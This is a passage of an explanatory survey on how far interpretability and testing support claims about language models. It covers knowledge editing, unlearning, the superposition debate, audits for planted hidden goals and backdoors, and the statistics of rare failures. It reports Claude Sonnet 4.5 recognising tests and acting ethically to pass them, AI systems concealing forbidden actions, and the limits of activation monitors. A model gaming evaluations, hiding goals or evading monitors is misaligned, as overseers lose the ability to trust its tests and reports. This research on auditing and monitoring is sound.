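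These results refute the assumption that a fact is easiest to change where tracing finds it. Hase and colleagues treat where activations carry information as a separate question, and the results don't refute causal tracing as a way to answer it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, a strong edit in one layer may override what others contribute. More recent evidence that models recall facts through several paths is consistent with this, and Barez and colleagues also describe information in transformers as redundant.

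The edits succeeded anyway because the explanation only helped Meng and colleagues find a group of layers where editing works. The equation for W′ holds whether or not the layer ever stored "Seattle", and ROME finds v by running the model and checking that "Paris" becomes likely. The evidence that the model will answer "Paris" to the tested questions comes from its answers during testing.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied MEMIT to models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the same kind of location as in left-to-right models, but the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with that location, so they chose the layers by measuring how well edits worked.

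### What else an edit should change

Developers usually want an edited model to behave as if the new fact were true, not just to answer one question differently, and they want its other behaviour to stay the same. Edited models have done badly in behavioural tests of this wider guarantee, and they would have done so even if tracing had identified the best layer every time.

Editing a fact is difficult partly because other facts depend on it. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of 5,000 edits with questions about such consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then list Prince among Carminowe's siblings and give Nicholas as a brother of the founder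 of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answers about Prince's real sister and his mother should still be correct.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models and found that the edits often failed to carry over to implied facts. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that change the weights score below 50% on this test. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better than any of them. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME changes an association in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's most famous landmark.

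The problem persists in 2026 and also affects methods that don't locate facts first. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports very low scores on implied facts for GPT-2 models edited by fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), most edits succeeded on direct questions, but the models did much worse when they had to combine the new fact with others, even when the new fact was in the prompt.

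### Tests closer to real use

Even the direct answers are less reliable than first reported. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions and used six methods to correct the ones that models got wrong. After editing, Llama 2 answered an average of only 38.5% of those questions correctly across the six methods, whereas earlier work had typically reported about 96%.

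Most of the gap came from how researchers had scored the answers. The usual test gave the model the correct preceding words at every step, so an early mistake couldn't lead to others. It also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let the models write until they stopped on their own, some repeated the answer over and over. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about when April Fools' Day ends at noon, but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

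The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 2. For the last column, the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another and then tested all of them.

| Method | How it works | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Locates, then edits | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | Locates, then edits | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 |
| FT-M | Fine-tunes a small part | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
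| MEND | Uses a second network to predict the edit | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | Adds a separate memory | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| GRACE | Adds a separate memory | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The two methods that locate facts before editing them did better on single edits than three of the other four methods, so it is hard to attribute the drop in the realistic test to a flaw in the theory that facts can be located.

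A single edit had only a minor effect on the model's answers to unrelated questions, but after 1,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, the model could answer almost none of them correctly. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches, each new batch damaged the earlier edits. Meng and colleagues had presented ROME as a research tool for changing one fact at a time, so they did not claim that it would work for repeated edits. More recent methods such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit have much smaller side effects, according to Barez and colleagues.

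Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, also avoided this collapse by making each batch of edits preserve the previous ones. After 2,000 edits with MEMIT, a Llama 3 model gave the new answer to 98.2% of direct questions from one dataset, but it still gave that answer 69.4% of the time when the researchers added "not". For example, after an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, a model might complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested had this problem on three of the four datasets. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions, and on the fourth dataset MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated questions.

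The way these edits work probably explains part of this. A model that reads from left to right has the same activations at "Darrieux" whether the next words are "is" or "is not", because those words come later. The edited MLP therefore returns the same new value in both cases, and later layers have to account for the "not". The weakness comes from editing at the subject's last token. Hase and colleagues' results give no reason to doubt that this token matters, so a part of the explanation that may well be correct led to an edit with a serious flaw.

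Park and Jo found that their edits worked for one-token answers but deteriorated sharply as answers got longer, another failure that has nothing to do with location. These models fill in a long answer over several steps, and the method had prepared the edit only for the first step, when the whole answer is blank. Preparing it for partly filled answers as well fixed much of the problem. The problem would hardly have shown up on CounterFact, where about 98% of the new answers are a single token for one of the models tested.

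Editing is also difficult in models that reason in writing before they answer. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes cases in which a model gives the new fact when it answers immediately but not when it reasons first. The new fact appears in its reasoning but is labelled fictional, and the model returns to the old one. This may be because many test edits are implausible, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan. *CRANE* (2026) reports that in reasoning models that handle images and text, methods that change the weights enough for an edit to generalise also destroy the format of the model's reasoning. Edits made with gentler methods don't generalise.

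### Removing knowledge after training

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, such as personal data or facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. It can support two guarantees. One is that the model, as released, won't answer ordinary questions on the subject. The other is that the knowledge won't return after further training, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can download and continue training them.

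The second guarantee depends on whether unlearning deletes knowledge or only suppresses it. After deletion, the model would have to learn the subject again from scratch, whereas further training may restore knowledge that was only suppressed. Ordinary questions can't distinguish the two cases, because the model fails to answer them either way.

A better test is to train the model further on harmless text about other subjects. If the missing knowledge comes back, the new text can't have supplied it, so it must still have been in the weights. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) points to evidence of this kind against many unlearning methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) observed this recovery after circuit breaking, one of the most resistant methods in earlier comparisons. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on a dangerous subject point in a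 completely different direction, which is supposed to scramble the information. The model then does poorly on questions about the subject, but unrelated training quickly reverses the effect.

The claim that these unlearning methods delete knowledge has been refuted, and so has the guarantee that the knowledge is permanently gone. The guarantee about ordinary questions still holds for the released weights, because it is based on tests of those weights. But if the bank downloads such a model and trains it on its own e-mails, it may unknowingly restore the dangerous knowledge, so it would have to repeat the tests.

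Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a more targeted method that relies on an explanation of the model's internals. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to a concept, then changes the MLP weights that activate those features. This brought accuracy on the unwanted concepts close to chance while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Near-chance accuracy is good evidence for the first guarantee, but evidence for the second has to come from tests after further training, however convincing the features look.

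### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They filtered its training data in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the rest and removed those that it judged to contain the unwanted knowledge.

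The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, which made up 8.4% of the main training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the standard version by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of general knowledge.

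The table compares the filtered models with an unfiltered one that went through circuit breaking.

| Test | Circuit breaking | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Low scores | Low scores |
| After further training on unrelated text | Knowledge quickly returns | No change |
| After further training on the missing subject | Knowledge returns much sooner | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |
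| With a document containing the answer in the prompt | Mostly fails to answer | Answers well |

The third test trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models withstood over ten times more training than models with the best safeguards added after the original training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training. The researchers accept that someone able to run a short training job could probably run a longer one, but they expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. The guarantee therefore covers only a limited amount of further training.

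The case for filtering depends mainly on the training data. It assumes that the filter removed nearly all the relevant documents and that the model can't infer the missing facts from the rest. Researchers can check the first assumption by inspecting the data, and the tests above provide evidence about both. Neither method requires a theory of where the model stores its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that there has been little research on what deep ignorance looks like inside a network. Some researchers use behaviour to draw conclusions about a model's internals, treating resistance to further training as evidence that it lacks the internal machinery for a dangerous capability.

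Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it or that it can find by searching the web. Circuit breaking helped with this, and combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no defence worked in every test. Adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the documents still taught them the vocabulary of the subject.

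Filtering training data may also work only for precise knowledge. When other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialist facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can produce rude text or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge. Their evidence comes from fairly small models that were not trained to follow instructions, and from questions that test only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Applying the method to an existing model also requires retraining it from scratch, which Barez and colleagues consider the method's main drawback.

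## The dispute over superposition and the audits that used it

A developer judging a finished model can no longer filter its training data, but can look inside the model for signs of trouble, such as a hidden goal. One of the main tools for this, the sparse autoencoder, comes from research on superposition, the hypothesis that networks store concepts as overlapping directions. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the hypothesis is wrong, at least about neurons. By then, auditors had used sparse autoencoders and related tools on language models for more than a year. How well the auditors' conclusions hold up depends on what they measured and what they only inferred.

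### Three concepts in two numbers

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a picture contains a car, a dog or a boat. It can't give each concept its own number, but it can give each one a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

car = (1, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each of the two recorded numbers by the concept's corresponding number, adds the results and turns a negative total into zero. For a picture of a car, the check for "car" gives 1. The checks for "dog" and "boat" both give −0.5, which becomes 0. The network can therefore tell the three concepts apart as long as each picture contains only one. If a picture contains a car and a dog, the record is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for "car" and "dog" both give 0.5 instead of 1. If a picture contains all three, the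 record is (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture.

Such clashes are rare if the concepts are rare. If each of three concepts appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 3% of pictures contain at least one, but only about 0.03% contain two or more. Thousands of neurons leave room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles, so each pair interferes only slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that superposition can arise naturally in small artificial networks.

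In the example, the first number is 1 for a car and −0.5 for both a dog and a boat, so no simple label fits it. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible explanation of it.

If the explanation is right, there is little point in studying neurons one at a time, and researchers first have to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It converts the activations x into a long list of feature strengths f, and then converts the list back into an approximation x′ of the original:

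f = ReLU(Ax + b), x′ = Df + c

In the standard design, training adjusts A, b, D and c to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises errors in the approximation, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is a direction, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs on which its feature is strong. With enough pictures, an autoencoder with three features should find the directions for car, dog and boat without any labels.

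The method produces a list of features whether or not the network stores concepts this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that it can produce plausible features even for a network with random weights.

### A second look at the original evidence

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer had an obvious meaning. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped collect this evidence and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field had misread it.

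The most important example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A feature that detected cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons in the next part of the network. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of those neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, so there is no reason to think that the network is storing the car feature there. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

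Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The model's size and the training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, the smaller versions should have mixed more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars.

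In early studies, neurons in language models had looked even less interpretable than those in InceptionV1. In 2023, a rater scored neurons in a small Anthropic model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". By contrast with the earlier results, his preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

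These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines and stories about other voyages. Another first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to respond to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation and counts such responses as related, but a stricter judge might count two or three jobs. He describes the figures as a rough pointer. The retrained image model is stronger evidence because he changed its design and observed the result.

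### Tests on current language models

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a component called a router sends each token to a few "experts", which are separate groups of neurons. They ran four main tests:

- They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.
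- They gave a second model a short description of a neuron and asked it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- They switched a neuron off and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- They had a model write text from the description. The text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

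These results are more convincing than a plausible label, since each description was tested on predictions that could have failed. The second test is fairly easy, though, because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, including a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second use for tornadoes.

The first test provides little evidence about rare failures. Loss is an average over a large amount of text, so a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million has almost no effect on it. Even if the weak activations were essential to that behaviour, removing them would still raise the loss by about 2.9%.

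In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about neurons. Their paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They used this to trace circuits through the neurons without training a second model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion weights is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An earlier automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that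 activate it, didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others. By moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another, they also found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In other experiments, they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

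### Which parts of the hypothesis survive

The new evidence mostly concerns neurons in a transformer's MLPs. Each layer reads from the *residual stream*, the running total to which all the layers add their outputs, and superposition could occur there even if the neurons are clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds this view about networks that are close to full capacity. She gives four reasons:

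1. Superposition everywhere in a network would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Correcting the errors that interference causes would probably cost more than it saves.
4. A method that splits MLPs into their working components finds fewer components than there are neurons.

The sizes of real models illustrate her second reason. The Llama model with the "John" neuron has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 neurons, and each adds its output to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers. If many of those neurons have separate meanings, the stream has too few axes for each meaning to have its own. Researchers often train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so the original reason for using them there would still apply.

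*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. The paper measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. As models grew, the share of neurons needed usually fell (from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family), but the number rose.

| Family | Size in weights | Neurons needed per token |
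|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A complete explanation of how the largest Gemma model chooses one token might therefore have to cover 286,000 neurons, even if each has a clear meaning. Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes a "shared expert" that processes every token, which the 92.2% figure excludes. With it included, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Cammarata also claims that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

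The other objection is that a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the texts researchers use to study it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that interpretability was supposed to help anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. They also note that outsiders don't know whether the results apply to models whose designs the leading companies keep secret.

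Older image models still provide evidence against using neurons to explain networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components (the main patterns in which neurons vary together) gave more complete and easier to understand explanations than neurons did. This may be compatible with Cammarata's account, since he agrees that the original InceptionV1 had messy late layers and attributes this to its design.

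Superposition is therefore disputed but not refuted. The evidence seems to refute the old interpretation of the car circuit. It also counts heavily against the idea that InceptionV1's last layer was unreadable because the network had too few neurons, since a network of the same size learned a readable one. The belief that almost no neurons in language models have a usable description also looks wrong. But the residual stream may still store more concepts than it has dimensions, and the evidence doesn't affect the toy models, which show only that superposition can occur.

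### An audit for a planted goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden goal. According to Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, some researchers gave the model the goal through fine-tuning, and others tried to find it without knowing what it was. Google DeepMind says sparse autoencoders have been useful for extracting a hidden goal, among other tasks.

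The people who planted the goal know what it is, so they can check the auditors' answer. The auditors use features to help them search, so the check would be just as good even if they found a clue by reading a feature whose label was wrong.

A report that a model has no hidden goal is harder to check. One way to support it is to measure how often auditors find planted goals. Suppose they find 90% of them, never report a goal that isn't there, and initially give a new model a 10% chance of having one. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

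(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1%

This calculation doesn't involve superposition either, but it assumes goals that arise by accident in ordinary training are as easy to find as planted ones. If the auditors would find only 30% of accidental goals, the chance that the model has one is still 7.2% after a clean report. A faithful and complete explanation of the model would make this assumption unnecessary, but no such explanation exists.

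Auditors can also find hidden behaviour with tools based on the opposite theory. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. The fine-tuned models had known problems, such as backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find these problems. Success at finding hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence for either theory about how networks store concepts.

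### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Anthropic used a model's internals in a different way before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model was much better than earlier ones at recognising tests, and Google DeepMind reports that the model chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

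Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to remove this recognition by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations or subtracting one while it runs. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described the procedure in a talk that month. According to Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team:

1. recorded the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user";
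2. took the difference between them;
3. subtracted this difference while the model went through the tests again.

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would give cleaner directions for concepts, did no better than this vector.

The 8% is a measurement, but it is an interpretation that the vector represents the recognition of tests and that the model misbehaved *because* it no longer recognised them. Any large disturbance might make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that such a change isn't just a side effect of the intervention.

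Researchers can compare this result with the effect of subtracting random vectors of the same length. If that also raised the rate to 8%, the chosen vector would have no special connection with tests. If the rate stayed at 0%, general damage would be an unlikely explanation, but the chosen vector might still do something other than its label suggests, such as weakening the model's caution. Researchers can narrow this down by checking whether the steered model mentions tests less often and still answers ordinary questions well.

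*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with labels. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations. It is a broader assumption than superposition, and much of the reasoning about steering and probes depends on it. If it is right, a longer vector should express the same concept more strongly, and the sum of two vectors should express both concepts. Hewitt found one direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. He also found two vectors that steered towards different tasks but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

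Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they may not be directions that the network normally uses. He replies that nobody has given a good reason to call other steering vectors more natural, and that optimised ones steer better. He accepts that some directions may behave as the hypothesis predicts, but researchers running an audit should still test a vector at the exact strength they use, instead of assuming that it has the same effect at every strength.

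The original 0% had seemed to support a guarantee about how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in use. The model's recognition of the tests weakens that support, whatever the vector represents. The 8% comes from a model with altered activations, so it doesn't estimate how often the released model misbehaves. It does show that the tests could still elicit misaligned behaviour under some internal conditions, which gives Anthropic a reason to investigate further.

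### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary text instead of a sparse autoencoder's list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

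According to some of the descriptions in the audit, Claude believed it was being evaluated, even though it had not said so. The method doesn't require superposition, but its descriptions might still be wrong. Training doesn't explicitly reward the first copy for being faithful or even readable. The first copy could write something false about the model that still helps the second copy, because both have learned to associate those words with a certain activation.

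Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. Changing the prompt is particularly useful because it tests behaviour directly. If removing a clue that the model is being tested changes what it does, auditors have evidence that the clue matters, even if the tool's description was inaccurate. Without such a check, the evidence for a claim about an unspoken belief comes mainly from the tool.

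The researchers also tested the tool on a model they had deliberately misaligned. AI agents equipped with it were better at finding out what was wrong than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is direct evidence that the descriptions are useful, though it doesn't establish that any particular one is true.

### Why a probe can work under a wrong theory

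Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected a classifier built from a few readable features to depend on the concept itself rather than on accidental patterns in the training data, and so to work better than an ordinary probe on new kinds of input. This proved mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor, and the team decided to give the method a lower priority.

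Nanda still considers sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" for suggesting hypotheses about a model when researchers don't know what to look for. But he says they "lost to dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when researchers wanted to detect or change a concept they already had in mind. He objects to judging methods by how completely they seem to explain a network when researchers could measure what the methods are good for. He gave this talk almost a year before Goodfire's essay, but the same standard applies to neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

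A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the bank trains one on its language model's activations to detect e-mails from fraudsters. On new labelled e-mails, the probe catches 95% of the fraudulent ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. To obtain these figures, the bank only has to compare alarms with labels. It doesn't matter whether the model stores fraud as a direction, uses superposition, or ever uses the information that the probe reads.

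The same figures could come from a probe that detects something else. Suppose 95% of the fraudulent e-mails in the bank's collection sound urgent, and only 1% of the honest ones do. A probe that detects only urgency will catch 95% of the fraud and wrongly flag 1% of the honest e-mails. If fraudsters then learn to write calmly, so that only 20% of their e-mails sound urgent, the probe will catch just 20%. The original test result was accurate for the e-mails it covered, but it doesn't apply to the new ones. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

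A smaller share of the probe's alarms can also be correct if fraud is rarer in real e-mails than in the test, even if the probe works exactly as before. If half of the test e-mails were fraudulent, about 99% of the alarms were correct. If only 1 in 1,000 real e-mails is fraudulent, 100,000 e-mails contain 100 fraudulent ones. The probe catches 95 of these and raises 999 false alarms, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are correct.

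A correct explanation could help the bank anticipate the first problem. Engineers who knew that the probe was detecting urgency would know to test it on calm e-mails. A wrong explanation could do harm, as it did in the earlier example of the bank's leak tests, because engineers who thought the direction represented "fraud itself" might see no reason to collect calm examples. Even without an explanation, the bank can protect itself by testing the probe on e-mails that differ from the training set in as many ways as possible, and by repeating the test as fraudsters change their methods. Hewitt similarly recommends relying on strong evaluations rather than on confidence in linearity.

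### From full explanation to usefulness

Google DeepMind announced in the December 2025 post that it was moving away from its earlier goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team was disappointed with its own progress and that of others, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length or act over many steps. Sparse autoencoders' approximation errors showed no sign of going away. Networks also often compensate when researchers switch a part off, which makes such experiments hard to interpret.

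The team now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which researchers can test today and which resemble problems they expect to matter later. One example is stopping Sonnet 4.5 from recognising when it is being tested, since more capable models are likely to have the same problem. The team starts with simple methods, such as changing the prompt, steering and probes, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail. It limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks, then looks for a task that can confirm the findings. It doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work with more time.

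Nanda said one aim of the older approach was to explain a model so fully that researchers could "say for sure there's no deception there". This would guarantee that something is absent, and such guarantees need an explanation more than any other kind. The methods the team now favours can show that a model behaves badly or help correct a known problem, but they can't prove that no other problem exists.

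Goodfire's findings offer some hope of returning to the older aim, since Cammarata thinks researchers can now study networks directly. But even if his estimate is right, nobody would understand 20,000 to 40,000 of every million neuron poles. Researchers who understood what each of the others does would still need to explain how they work together, which proved difficult even in AlgoZoo's network of 16 neurons.

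Anthropic made a similar change a year after Google DeepMind. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

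One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and their outputs alone may not show investigators why they did so.

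The less a model's written reasoning reveals, the more its developers have to rely on monitors that inspect its activations. Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors has become more urgent. But as with the bank's probe, good results in testing may not carry over to new conditions, so these monitors can only add evidence to a guarantee that also has other support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's update, says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

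## Testing language models without an explanation of how they work

Many claims about language models are made without any information about the models' internals. For example, a developer gives a model thousands of tasks on which it might do something dangerous, counts how often it does, and draws a conclusion about its behaviour after release. Refuting a mechanistic explanation can't weaken such a claim, because the claim doesn't depend on one. But the developer needs a reason to think that the model will behave after release as it did in the tests.

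### The rule of three

The bank's limit of about 3 failures in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tests is one case of a general rule. For n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of a clean result is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

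p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that failed as often as the bank's limit allows would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses. A developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in 100 million uses.

The most important assumption is still that the test e-mails are a random sample of those the model will receive in use. If fraudsters write 1% of the real e-mails the bank receives but none of the test e-mails, the model could leak an account number in every reply to a fraudster and still pass every test. Its failure rate would then be 1%, over 30 times the supposed limit.

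The tests must also be independent. Suppose the bank runs 100 prompts 100 times each, and the model always handles a given prompt the same way. The bank then learns only as much as it would from 100 tests, so the limit is 3%. If the program that checks the answers misses half of all leaks, the limit doubles. If engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes a fixed set of e-mails, the final clean run is no longer a random sample.

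When behaviour is harder to judge than leaking a number, the test result can depend heavily on how the answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers from fine-tuned models with different AI judges and cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also found that many studies of how narrow fine-tuning leads to broader misbehaviour use only about 50 questions. Even if none of the 50 answers were misaligned, the upper limit on the misalignment rate would be about 6%.

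### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely the model is to fail on each query, which they call the query's elicitation probability. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single test will probably record a pass, but the elicitation probability is 0.001.

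The worst query in a large set usually has a higher elicitation probability than the worst in a small one. Jones and colleagues use this trend to forecast the worst query that a model will meet in use:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
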